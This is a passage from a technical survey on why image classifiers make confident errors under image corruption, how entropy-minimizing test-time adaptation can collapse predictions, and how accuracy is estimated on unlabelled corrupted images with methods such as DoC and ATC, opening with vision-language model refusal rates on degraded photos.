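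Newer models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues used photographs taken by blind people, some of them blurred, badly lit or partly blocked. Gemma 4 12B refused 71% of the questions about poor photographs, Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and InternVL3.5-8B only 8%. None of the nine models refused more than 3% of the questions about clear photographs. Asking four of the models for short answers lowered their refusal rates on poor photographs from 27–71% to 11–43%.

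These rates show that several models react to bad photographs, but they don't show that the models refuse the particular questions they would get wrong. Models also often keep the same answer when the image is degraded. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models gave the same answer under the strongest blur as on the sharp image for 45% to 58% of questions. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses or obvious from the question alone.

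The best evidence that a VLM can detect a problem without reporting it comes from videos. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses pairs of simulated physics videos in which one version hides the outcome or stops before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt, and 83% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Its refusals of answerable questions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, and altering those activations made the model refuse more or less often. Blocking the view differs from adding noise or fog, though, and the classifier detects missing evidence, not wrong answers.

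## Why some corruptions produce confident errors

A confident error is a wrong prediction with low entropy. The number of confident errors a corruption produces depends on how it changes the network's features, which are the numbers the last hidden layer computes for each image. The final layer turns these features into class scores, so images with similar features receive similar predictions.

### Clusters and boundaries

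Training pulls the features of each class into a cluster and pushes the clusters apart. The final layer divides the feature space into one region per class, and the network predicts the class whose region contains the image's features. Two neighbouring classes have equal scores at the boundary between their regions. Corrupting an image can change its features but does not move the boundaries, which depend only on the final layer's weights.

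With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference z between the two scores, which statisticians call the logit. The first class has probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

so the network predicts the first class when z is positive and the second when z is negative. Entropy is 0.69 nats at the boundary (z = 0) and falls towards zero on both sides. It reflects how far an image is from the boundary, but not whether the image is on the correct side.

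Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, derived the best arrangement of clusters for K equally common classes. Each cluster is small and lies in the same direction as its class's weights, and the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(K − 1). For two classes the cosine is −1, so the clusters lie opposite each other. The final layers of trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, except that the weights of related classes, such as breeds of dog, pointed in more similar directions. A corruption can therefore probably push an image from one breed of dog to another more easily than from "dog" to "lorry".

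### Shrinking, scattering and moving

Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed logits centred at +4 and −4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A corruption could shrink the logits towards the boundary, scatter them more widely, or move one cluster into the other class's region. These are the results for five versions of the example:

| Logits | Error | Average entropy | AUROC for errors |
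|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.003% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| All logits halved | 0.003% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation raised to 4 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation raised to 8 | 31% | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Second class moved to +6, first class unchanged | 50% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Halving the logits triples the average entropy but leaves the error unchanged, because no logit changes sign. Shorter features have this effect because each class score is proportional to their length, apart from a constant added by the final layer. Pearce and colleagues show that the length acts exactly like a temperature, and they found that the constants tend to be small in trained networks. They also found that unfamiliar images, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits, tend to have shorter features than the training images. A corruption that washes out detail may also shorten the features, which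 would make the network underconfident.

Up to a standard deviation of about 4, scattering raises both entropy and error because more images end up near the boundary and more cross it. Above that, many images land far beyond the boundary, so average entropy falls while error keeps rising.

Moving a cluster weakens the link between entropy and error the most. When only the second class moves, the model misclassifies all of its images, usually with lower entropy than the correct predictions, so the AUROC falls to 0.08, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. If the second class moved to +4 instead, the two clusters would overlap completely, and no score computed from the logit could separate correct predictions from errors.

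### Adding the same amount to every logit

A corruption can also make every image look more like one class. In the same example, this means adding a constant to all the logits:

| Added to every logit | Centre of second class | Entropy at that centre | Average entropy, both classes | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.003% |
| 2 | −2 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 25% |
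| 6 | +2 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 49% |
| 8 | +4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 10 | +6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |

When 6 is added, the classifier misclassifies about 98% of the second class. The entropy at the centre of that class is near 0.37, four times the clean value of 0.09, so entropy still gives some warning. When 10 is added, the classifier misclassifies nearly the whole class, but the entropy at its centre is only 0.02, well below the clean value. Someone monitoring average entropy would think the images had become easier, and an accuracy estimate based on confidence would be far too high.

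Average entropy rises and then falls as the constant grows, while error only rises. Adding 2 and adding 6 give almost the same average entropy (0.20 and 0.19), but the error is 1% in the first case and 49% in the second, so entropy alone can't distinguish them. Low entropy indicates a correct prediction only if the clusters stay on their own side of the boundary.

In this version of the example, entropy still ranks the wrong predictions above the correct ones, with an AUROC of almost exactly 1, because adding 10 moves the centre of the first class to +14, where entropy is about 0.00001. But an entropy cut-off chosen on clean images would accept nearly all of the errors, much as in Case B.

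Looking for unusual features would not help here either. The first class's images lie ten standard deviations from the nearest clean cluster, and the second class's only two, so a detector based on that distance would flag the correct predictions and miss most of the errors. This may partly explain why the Mahalanobis method separated right from wrong predictions poorly on corrupted images. Pearce and colleagues, who did not study corruptions, similarly concluded that confidence fails on unfamiliar images mainly because their features overlap with those of the training images, and less because they lie far from the clusters.

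### Why entropy ignores the side of the boundary

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* proves that entropy does not depend on the sign of the logit. Replacing z with −z turns p into 1 − p, which swaps the two classes' probabilities and so leaves entropy unchanged.

The paper then considers two versions of a network that both give every image a logit of magnitude at least M, but with opposite signs on some set of images S, so they predict opposite classes for every image in S. When M is large, both versions have entropy close to zero (at most 0.0005 nats if M is 10), so entropy can't be used to tell which one is right more often.

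The paper also claims, incorrectly, that the two versions have different error rates unless every image in S has the same true label. Suppose S contains one frog and one lorry, and one version labels both "frog" while the other labels both "lorry". The true labels differ, but each version makes one mistake. If the versions agree outside S, their error rates are equal exactly when each is right on half of S. The paper's main point still holds, because an even split isn't guaranteed.

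The proof also assumes that both versions exist. A method that adjusts under 1% of a network's parameters may be unable to reverse its predictions on an arbitrary set of images, so the proof alone doesn't show how often entropy is misleading in practice. The paper provides some evidence from five runs of DeYO, a test-time adaptation method that minimizes entropy on selected images. The runs used ImageNet-C zoom blur at severity 5 and differed only in their random seed. Their final entropies were between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. All five runs still seem to have improved accuracy, since their average matches the paper's result for a ViT that was 27.1% accurate without adaptation.

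### Prediction bias

The clearest sign that images have crossed into another class's region is prediction bias, a skew in how often the network predicts each class compared with how often the class occurs. Nielen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet-C and on microscope images from a breast cancer dataset. For the microscope images, they trained a network at one hospital and tested it at others. The table compares the earlier fog result with three others by the share of images in one class:

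| Images | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before any adaptation, about 99% or more of the "geyser" predictions on fog must have been wrong, because there were far too few real geysers to account for them. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog gives images a texture like that of geysers. At hospital 5, the network labelled only 15.0% of the images as tumours, when the true share was 50.4%. Even if all of those predictions were right, the network missed at least 70% of the tumour images.

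Nielen and colleagues attribute the skew to merging clusters. Corruption shifts some clusters towards their neighbours and partly across a fixed boundary. The network then assigns some images to the wrong class, so it predicts some classes too often and others too rarely.

The two ImageNet-C conditions differ in severity as well as type, so they don't show that noise in general causes less bias than fog. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, a ResNet-50 of the same design was 54.5% accurate on Gaussian noise at severity 3 and 33.6% on fog at severity 5. It would be fairer to compare fog with noise at severity 5, where the model was 18.0% accurate.

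The share of images assigned to each class also doesn't show how confident the network was. The network classified a quarter of the fog images as geysers, but those images could have been just over the decision boundary, with high entropy. The fog result is strong evidence that a corruption can move images into one class's region, but weaker evidence that the resulting errors were confident before adaptation.

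### How entropy minimization turns bias into collapse

Minimizing entropy can make these errors confident. With two classes, the slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p)

so lowering the entropy pushes each logit away from zero on whichever side it already lies. The push is strongest at a logit of about 1.5 in either direction and almost disappears for very confident predictions.

All the images share the same adjustable parameters, so their effects on those parameters compete. In the worked example, suppose that adaptation can only add one constant to every logit. If the corruption has added 2, the second class, at −2, pushes the constant down much harder than the first class, at +6, pushes it up, so adaptation moves both classes back towards where they started. If the corruption has added 6, both classes push the constant up and adaptation makes the shift larger. Adaptation switches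 from reducing the shift to increasing it when the network misclassifies just under half of the second class, and so assigns about 74% of all images to the first class.

The hospital results fit this arithmetic. At hospital 4, the network labelled 62.8% of images "normal", and entropy minimization almost removed the skew. At hospital 5, it labelled 85.0% "normal", and after entropy minimization the network stopped predicting tumours. These cases show that entropy minimization can reduce a mild bias as well as amplify a severe one. However, two cases can't confirm a threshold, and real adaptation changes more than one constant.

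Nielen and colleagues describe the amplification as a feedback loop. Images with similar features receive similar updates, so entropy minimization tightens a merged cluster instead of separating it. Each update moves more images with uncertain predictions into the dominant class, so the next update starts with a larger bias toward that class. On fog at severity 5, predictions concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches. Adapting only on low-entropy images would not reliably prevent this, because misclassified images deep inside the wrong class's region also have low entropy.

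The strongest evidence that bias drives the collapse comes from correcting the bias directly. Nielen and colleagues multiply each image's entropy by

weight = 1 / (K × share of images given the same predicted class)

where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and 25.5% of images labelled "geyser", each of those images gets a weight of about 0.004, compared with 1 for an image whose predicted class has a 0.1% share. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.4% to 48.8%, averaged over the 15 corruption types, while Tent reached only 32.2%. Tent also fell to chance on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, while the weighted version never did.

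The weights rely on the classes being about equally common over recent batches. When images arrived grouped by class, the same method reached only 38.2%, although averaging the predicted shares over more batches raised this to 46.8%.

Low accuracy alone doesn't predict collapse. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Tent adapted a ViT to one image at a time at severity 5:

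| Corruption | Accuracy before | Accuracy after Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9.5% | 51.2% |
| Snow | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Frost | 26.5% | 15.9% |
| Fog | 47.2% | 67.3% |

The ViT did worst on noise before adaptation, yet Tent greatly improved its accuracy there and reduced it on snow and frost. This would make sense if snow and frost moved many images into a few classes while noise spread its errors over many, but these accuracies can't confirm it. Fog made Nielen and colleagues' ResNet-50 collapse but caused no trouble for the ViT, so the network evidently affects which corruptions move clusters.

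*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that label each pixel as object or background. These networks can assign the more common label to every pixel.

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that entropy minimization lowered the entropy of wrong predictions almost as much as that of correct ones, by 0.44 on average compared with 0.50. An alternative objective in the same paper lowered entropy by 0.25 for correct predictions and raised it by 0.14 for wrong ones, so an adaptation method can make correct predictions more confident without doing the same to wrong ones.

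### Crowded embeddings in CLIP

CLIP, the pretrained encoder from the earlier comparisons, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does the same for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and predicts the class whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image embedding. All embeddings have length one, so corrupting an image can change only the direction of its embedding.

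Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, found that corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike. Their measure, the uniformity loss, averages exp(−d²) over pairs of images, where d is the distance between two embeddings. It equals 1 if all the embeddings are identical. These are some of their results at severity 5:

| ImageNet images | Accuracy | Average entropy | Uniformity loss |
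|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.0% | 0.748 | 0.513 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 1.061 | 0.601 |
| Fog | 34.4% | 1.681 | 0.665 |
| Contrast | 17.9% | 3.247 | 0.744 |
| Zoom blur | 17.7% | 2.245 | 0.715 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 3.773 | 0.855 |

If every pair of embeddings were equally far apart, the angle between any two would shrink from about 48° on clean images to 23° under Gaussian noise. Images with embeddings this close together get similar scores to one another for each class, so the same few classes are likely to score highest for many of them. Adachi and colleagues give an extreme example of how classification can fail under severe corruption, in which the model puts every image into one class.

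Crowding produces confident errors when the crowd lies close to one class's text embedding, which makes entropy low, but entropy is high if the crowd lies between many classes. CLIP's average entropy under noise suggests the second case, because 3.773 nats is what the model would have if it spread its probability evenly over about 44 classes. In Adachi and colleagues' figures, average entropy and error have a rank correlation of 0.95 across the 15 corruption types at this severity. Differences in severity can't explain the correlation, because all 15 types have the same severity. For this model, average entropy is a good guide to which corruptions cause the most errors, although contrast and zoom blur have nearly equal accuracy and entropies a full nat apart.

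Adachi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the crowding. Let X be the clean image, X′ the corrupted one and Z the embedding. Since Z depends on X only through X′,

H(Z) ≤ H(X) − H(X | X′) + H(Z | X)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the embeddings across images, not prediction entropy. Stronger corruption makes the clean image harder to recover, so H(X | X′) rises and the upper limit on H(Z) falls. This assumes that H(Z | X) stays roughly constant, which is doubtful for random noise because the same clean image can have a different embedding each time. Even if the upper limit falls, H(Z) has to fall only if it was close to that limit. For both reasons, the measured crowding is better evidence than this argument.

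Minimizing entropy alone severely reduced CLIP's accuracy on every type of corruption, and the average fell from 23.1% to 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. On brightness, where CLIP had been right on most images, accuracy fell from 54.9% to 0.7%, which suggests that collapse doesn't always require a severe corruption. Adachi and colleagues adjusted small matrices inside the attention layers, which may have let entropy minimization do more harm than Tent's adjustments to normalization.

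Encouraging varied predictions did not solve the problem either. Adachi and colleagues tried an objective that rewards confident predictions on single images and an even spread of classes over each batch. On its own, this objective gave an average accuracy of 0.9%. A model can meet both criteria by confidently assigning images to many different classes, even if those classes are wrong. Adding a term that kept predictions close to those of a slowly changing copy of the model raised average accuracy to 26.8%.

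### Features in a high-entropy state

*Feature Collapse Under Corruption*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers another explanation. It finds that natural corruptions often collapse a network's internal features into a "high-entropy state", so that predictions rely on a few fragile features. This is compatible with confident errors, which have low prediction entropy, because feature entropy can be high when prediction entropy is low.

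Suppose a corruption gives every image the same even level of activity across 100 features. Each image's activity is then as spread out as possible, but all the images are at the same point in feature space and get the same prediction. The prediction entropy is close to zero if that point is deep inside one class's region, and high if it is near several boundaries. High feature entropy could therefore occur together with the crowding that Adachi and colleagues measured, provided that "high-entropy" describes activity spread across the features of each image.

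Reliance on a few features could explain how a corruption moves images so far. If the logit depends on one feature with a weight of 5, a change of 2 in that feature moves the logit from −4 to +6. If it depends on many features with weights of 1, the same change in one of them moves the logit only to −2. This explanation is compatible with confident errors but doesn't predict them, because a change in a fragile feature could just as easily leave an image near the boundary.

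The paper's remedy is to train the network further on clean images and on altered versions of them with high feature entropy, keeping the original labels. This makes the network more accurate on corrupted images. Comparing the feature entropy of confident errors with that of errors with high prediction entropy, under the same corruption, would better test whether the account explains confident errors.

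## Estimating accuracy from confidence on unlabelled images

Without labels for the corrupted images, someone running a classifier can't count its confident errors, but they may still be able to estimate how many of its predictions are wrong in total. An accuracy estimator takes a fixed network, labelled source images not used to train the network, and unlabelled target images, and estimates the network's accuracy on the target images. Researchers test an estimator on target images whose labels they know but withhold from it. The estimation error is the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

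*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no accuracy estimator works for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different labels. Every estimator therefore has to assume something about the shift, and the simplest estimators assume something about the network's confidence.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

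The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence on the n target images:

estimated accuracy = C_T = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) / n

where c_i is the confidence on image i. If the network is calibrated on the target images, this equals its accuracy. The estimate can also be right without full calibration, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. For the same reason, its estimation error is never larger than the network's ECE on those images. But most networks become more overconfident as corruption gets stronger, and average confidence then overestimates accuracy.

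Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the difference of confidences (DoC) instead. If A_S is the accuracy on the source images and C_S the average confidence on them, then

estimated accuracy = A_S − (C_S − C_T)

DoC assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. Its formula is equivalent to C_T − (C_S − A_S), the average confidence on the target images minus the network's overconfidence on the source images. DoC therefore corrects for overconfidence already present on clean images, but not for any that the corruption adds.

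Case A from the discussion of calibration shows the difference. The source is its mild severity, with 97% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the target is its strong severity, with 78% confidence and 50% accuracy. Average confidence gives 78%. DoC subtracts the 7 points of source overconfidence and gives 71%. Temperature scaling fitted on the source images does better, at 62%, because it lowers middling confidences more than very high ones. All three estimates are well above the true accuracy of 50%.

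Guillory and colleagues' main version of DoC uses labelled sets of corrupted images to fit a straight line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence, and then applies that line to new kinds of shift. They tested 12 ImageNet networks on types of synthetic corruption that they had left out of the fitting. Assuming no drop in accuracy would have given an average error of 33 points. Average confidence had an error of 7.6 points and the fitted DoC 3.9, although the fitted DoC did worse than average confidence on defocus blur and Gaussian blur.

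They also tried average entropy in place of average confidence. This version needs the fitted line, because a change in nats doesn't translate directly into a change in accuracy. On six sets of natural images, including sketches and video frames, its error was 7.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the fitted DoC and 7.2 for DoC without the line. Entropy uses the whole output, but the extra information didn't help here. The later studies all use DoC without the fitted line, a version that needs no labelled corrupted images.

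### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging their confidences. It needs a score that is higher for safer predictions, and they tried both confidence and negative entropy, −H(p). The first step is to find the threshold t at which

(source images with score below t) / (all source images) = source error rate

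The same threshold then gives the estimate for the target images:

estimated error = (target images with score below t) / (all target images)

The table shows ten source images and ten target images, sorted by negative entropy. In practice nobody would know the last column.

| Source score | Source prediction | Target score | Target prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | right | −0.05 | right |
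| −0.05 | right | −0.12 | right |
| −0.10 | right | −0.30 | wrong |
| −0.15 | wrong | −0.55 | right |
| −0.25 | right | −0.70 | right |
| −0.40 | right | −0.90 | wrong |
| −0.60 | right | −1.00 | right |
| −0.80 | right | −1.20 | wrong |
| −1.10 | right | −1.45 | right |
| −1.50 | wrong | −1.80 | wrong |

Two of the ten source predictions are wrong, so the threshold has to leave two source images below it. Any value between −1.10 and −0.80 does this, and we use the midpoint, −0.95. Four target images score below −0.95, so the estimated error is 40% and the estimated accuracy is 60%. The estimate is exact, because four target predictions are wrong. This involves some luck with so few images, since other thresholds in the same gap give error estimates from 30% to 50%. With thousands of source images, the gap would usually be tiny.

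ATC gets the number of errors right here without finding out which images they are. Only two of the four target images below the threshold are wrong. The other two are false alarms, and they make up for two errors that score above the threshold. In general, for n target images,

estimated error − true error = (false alarms − missed errors) / n

ATC sets its confidence threshold so that, on the source images, the number of wrong predictions above it equals the number of correct predictions below it. It assumes that these two counts stay equal on the target images. They can be equal even when both are large, so a good ATC estimate is not evidence that the same threshold would be safe for accepting individual predictions.

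ATC doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because only the order of the scores matters. Halving every entropy would halve the threshold and leave the estimate unchanged. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with average confidences of 50% and 95%. ATC would always give them the same estimate, because they rank the same predictions in the same order.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that ATC's threshold will stay accurate on corrupted images, either. The network in the earlier example is 95% confident on 80% of clean images and 50% confident on the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. Its clean error is therefore 14%. If confidence varies slightly within each group, the threshold falls inside the less confident group, with 70% of that group below it. After a corruption that puts 70% of all images in the less confident group, 49% of images are below the threshold,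 so ATC estimates an error of 49%. The true error is only 36.5%, which average confidence and DoC both estimate exactly. ATC's assumption is therefore not simply a weaker form of calibration.

### Results on corrupted images in 2022

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on all 19 corruption types at five severities, or 95 target sets per benchmark. They trained each network with four random seeds and used the same labelled source images to fit the temperature and the threshold. The table gives the mean estimation error, in percentage points, for a DenseNet-121 before and after temperature scaling.

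| Estimator | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 16.50 | 11.91 | 23.61 | 13.10 | 24.62 | 8.51 |
| DoC | 13.87 | 11.08 | 14.60 | 10.14 | 13.55 | 7.90 |
| ATC with confidence | 4.65 | 4.25 | 5.50 | 4.75 | 3.34 | 2.53 |
| ATC with entropy | 4.21 | 3.87 | 4.72 | 4.94 | 2.61 | 4.89 |

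ATC had a much lower error than the other two methods on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling, its error with entropy was about a third of theirs. The choice between entropy and confidence mattered much less there, since their errors differed by only 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

The first two rows also indicate why average confidence is inaccurate. DoC subtracts the same number from every estimate for a given network, so if both methods overestimate accuracy on every target set, their errors differ by the network's overconfidence on the source images. On ImageNet this difference was about 11 points before temperature scaling and 0.6 points after. Scaling had removed nearly all the overconfidence on clean images, but average confidence was still off by 8.5 points, most of which was probably overconfidence added by the corruptions.

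These means combine mild and severe corruptions, so an average error of 4 points could include much larger errors at severity 5. But Garg and colleagues also plot individual target sets, and the ATC estimates for the DenseNet lie close to the true accuracies in those plots, which is a stronger result than a low average alone.

### Why temperature scaling can make ATC worse

Temperature scaling raised the error of ATC with entropy on ImageNet corruptions from 2.61 to 4.89 points. This increase is large compared with the standard deviations across seeds, which were 0.33 and 0.83 points. The error also rose with a ResNet-50, from 2.12 to 5.06 points.

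With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the images, and Garg and colleagues point out that a new order means a different threshold and a different estimate. Entropy is especially sensitive to this when there are many classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives these two predictions:

| Prediction | Confidence, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 1.2 | Entropy, T = 1.2 |
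|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes, zero elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

A temperature of 1.2 hardly changes the first prediction but nearly quadruples the entropy of the second, because it raises 999 tiny probabilities at once. Judged by entropy, the second prediction looks safer than the first before scaling and much less safe afterwards, even though it still has the higher confidence. If corruption spreads more probability over improbable classes, temperature scaling would exaggerate the effect on entropy, and too many target images could fall below the threshold.

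This is only a likely explanation, but some other results agree with it. With confidence as the score, scaling lowered ATC's error on ImageNet corruptions from 3.34 to 2.53 points. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, scaling also lowered the error of ATC with entropy, from 5.00 to 2.68 points. But the researchers trained the 200-class networks for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, so the number of classes may not be the whole reason.

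The source labels can't be used to choose the temperature, because ATC refits its threshold at each temperature and always matches the source error rate, whether or not that threshold will work on new images. Scaling also doesn't always make the estimates worse for a given network. On newly collected ImageNet photographs and sketches, it reduced the error of the entropy-based estimates for the same DenseNet from 2.06 points to 0.80. For ImageNet corruptions, the sensible choices seem to be confidence with scaling or entropy without it, which had nearly equal errors of 2.53 and 2.61 points.

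### Later comparisons

Later tests confirm ATC's advantage on ImageNet-C but not always on CIFAR-10-C. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared the same estimators on networks saved at several stages of training:

| Estimator | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 14.17 | 8.14 |
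| DoC | 14.16 | 8.96 |
| ATC with confidence | 14.11 | 2.57 |
| ATC with entropy | 14.23 | 4.07 |

The ImageNet-C figures are close to the 2022 results, but on CIFAR-10-C ATC's error is more than three times as large as in 2022 and no lower than that of average confidence. The partly trained networks may have contributed, although Garg and colleagues found that their results also held when training stopped early. ATC's low error on CIFAR-10-C therefore seems to depend on details of training that no one has identified.

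*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), tested networks trained on unbalanced data, in which some classes were up to 100 times as common as others. The target images came from 95 corrupted versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and from seven collections of skin photographs. Mean error over the three tasks was 4.38 points for ATC, 10.40 for DoC and 7.33 for average confidence after temperature scaling. The researchers chose the temperature that made average confidence equal source accuracy, so scaled confidence and DoC were both exact on the source images. Their difference on the target images fits the pattern in Case A, where scaling lowered the confidence of doubtful predictions by more than a fixed subtraction did.

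A single ATC threshold can also be wrong for individual classes when the classes are unbalanced. Giving each predicted class its own threshold lowered the error further, to 3.50 points. Temperature scaling made little difference to ordinary ATC, leaving its error at 4.45 points.

Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, tested ATC with unscaled entropy on five CIFAR-10-C corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5. They used 1,000 labelled clean images and 2,000 unlabelled corrupted ones for each estimate, and repeated each test 60 times with different images. For an EfficientNet-B0, the mean error of the accuracy estimates was 3.12 points in 12 of the 15 conditions. It was 29.59 points in the other three, where the network's features for clean and corrupted images were almost completely separable. The mean over all 15 conditions was 8.4 points, which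 is not typical of either group.

For a WideResNet trained to resist corruption, the estimation error was only 0.83 points in the nine conditions where the features overlapped more. Some of that must be sampling noise, because the network misclassifies about 5% of clean images, and a 5% error rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 0.7 points. An estimator can't be expected to do much better with so few source labels.

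Some researchers report how closely an estimate follows true accuracy across target sets instead of its estimation error. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, calculated R², the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line through the estimates explains. These are three of their scores on ImageNet-C for two networks:

| Score | R², DenseNet | R², ConvNeXt |
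|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.957 | 0.355 |
| Average confidence | 0.963 | 0.543 |
| ATC with confidence | 0.977 | 0.409 |

For the DenseNet, average entropy tracks accuracy almost as well as ATC does. But a high R² doesn't mean a low estimation error, because an estimate that is always 20 points too high has an R² of 1. Part of the correlation also comes from corruption severity. For ConvNeXt, which is underconfident on clean images, all three scores predict accuracy under corruption poorly.

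### A shift for which the threshold provably carries over

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple two-class problem with two features. The reliable feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its size is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The spurious feature is either +1 or −1 and usually agrees with the class, as a grassy background usually goes with a cow. The share of source images in which it agrees is q. In the target images this share can be anything from 0 to 1, but the reliable feature keeps the same distribution within each class.

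The classifier adds the two features with fixed weights to get a logit. The theorem covers any such classifier with a positive weight on the reliable feature. If its weight on the spurious feature is also positive and ATC uses n source images, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated error − true error| ≤ √( ln(8/δ) / (n × (1 − q)) )

This requires n to be at least 2 ln(4/δ) / (1 − q)². With 10,000 source images, q = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 7 points, and four times as many images would halve it. The factor 1 − q appears because all the errors come from images in which the spurious feature does not match the class, and the threshold depends on how many such images the source data contain.

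For example, suppose the size of the reliable feature lies between 1 and 5 and the spurious feature has a weight of 3. When the spurious feature agrees with the class, the logit for the correct class is between 4 and 8, so every prediction is correct and confident. When it disagrees, the logit is between −2 and 2, and half of the predictions are wrong because their logits are negative. If the spurious feature disagrees in 10% of the source images, the source error is 5%. To match this error, half of the disagreeing images must fall below the threshold, so the threshold is a logit of magnitude 1, or a confidence of 0.73.

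If the spurious feature disagrees in 60% of the target images, the true error rises to 30%. Half of the disagreeing images are still below the threshold, so ATC also gives 30%. The other two methods do much worse:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Average confidence | 96.8% | 82.8% |
| DoC | 95.0% | 81.1% |
| ATC | 95.0% | 70.0% |

Among the disagreeing images, correct and incorrect predictions have the same distribution of entropies, so entropy can't be used to separate them. ATC is still exact because the shift changes only the proportions of agreeing and disagreeing images. Within each group, the error rate and the share of images below the threshold stay the same, so the overall error rate and the overall share below the threshold rise together.

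Noise or blur can also change the features within each group, which the theorem doesn't cover. Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks. In the example, reducing its maximum from 5 to 3 makes the model misclassify all the disagreeing images but doesn't change the distribution of their entropies. The true error on the target images doubles to 60%, while ATC's estimate stays at 30%.

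## Where thresholded confidence gives wrong accuracy estimates

ATC assumes that a threshold fitted on source images will also balance false alarms and missed errors on the target images. Some of its failures come from a limit that applies to every accuracy estimator. Others come from the threshold itself, and researchers have proposed several fixes for those.

### Identical images, different error rates

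Garg and colleagues prove that full knowledge of the source data, including the labels, and of the exact frequency of each kind of target image is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target images. It is enough only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible value for the probability of each label given each image.

Suppose two sets of label probabilities are still possible, and some target images are more likely to be frogs under the first set than under the second. Take a classifier that labels those images "lorry", and labels "frog" any images that are less likely to be frogs under the first set. Its error rate is higher under the first set, but the unlabelled images are the same under both, so an estimator gets the same input and must be wrong in at least one case.

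Garg and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting covariate shift, in which each image keeps its label probabilities, with label shift. Under label shift, classes become more or less common, but the images within each class look the same as before. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but two colours are enough. Suppose 90% of frog images and 40% of lorry images are green, and the rest are grey. Half the source images show frogs, and a classifier labels every green image "frog" and every grey one "lorry". It is wrong on 25% of the source images, 65% of which are green. In the target data, 80% of the images are green:

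| Assumption | What follows for the target images | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 80% show frogs; the classifier mislabels 10% of frogs and 40% of lorries | 16% |
| Covariate shift | 31% of green images show lorries and 14% of grey ones show frogs, as in the source | 27% |

The error has either fallen by 9 points or risen by 2, and nobody can tell which from the unlabelled images.

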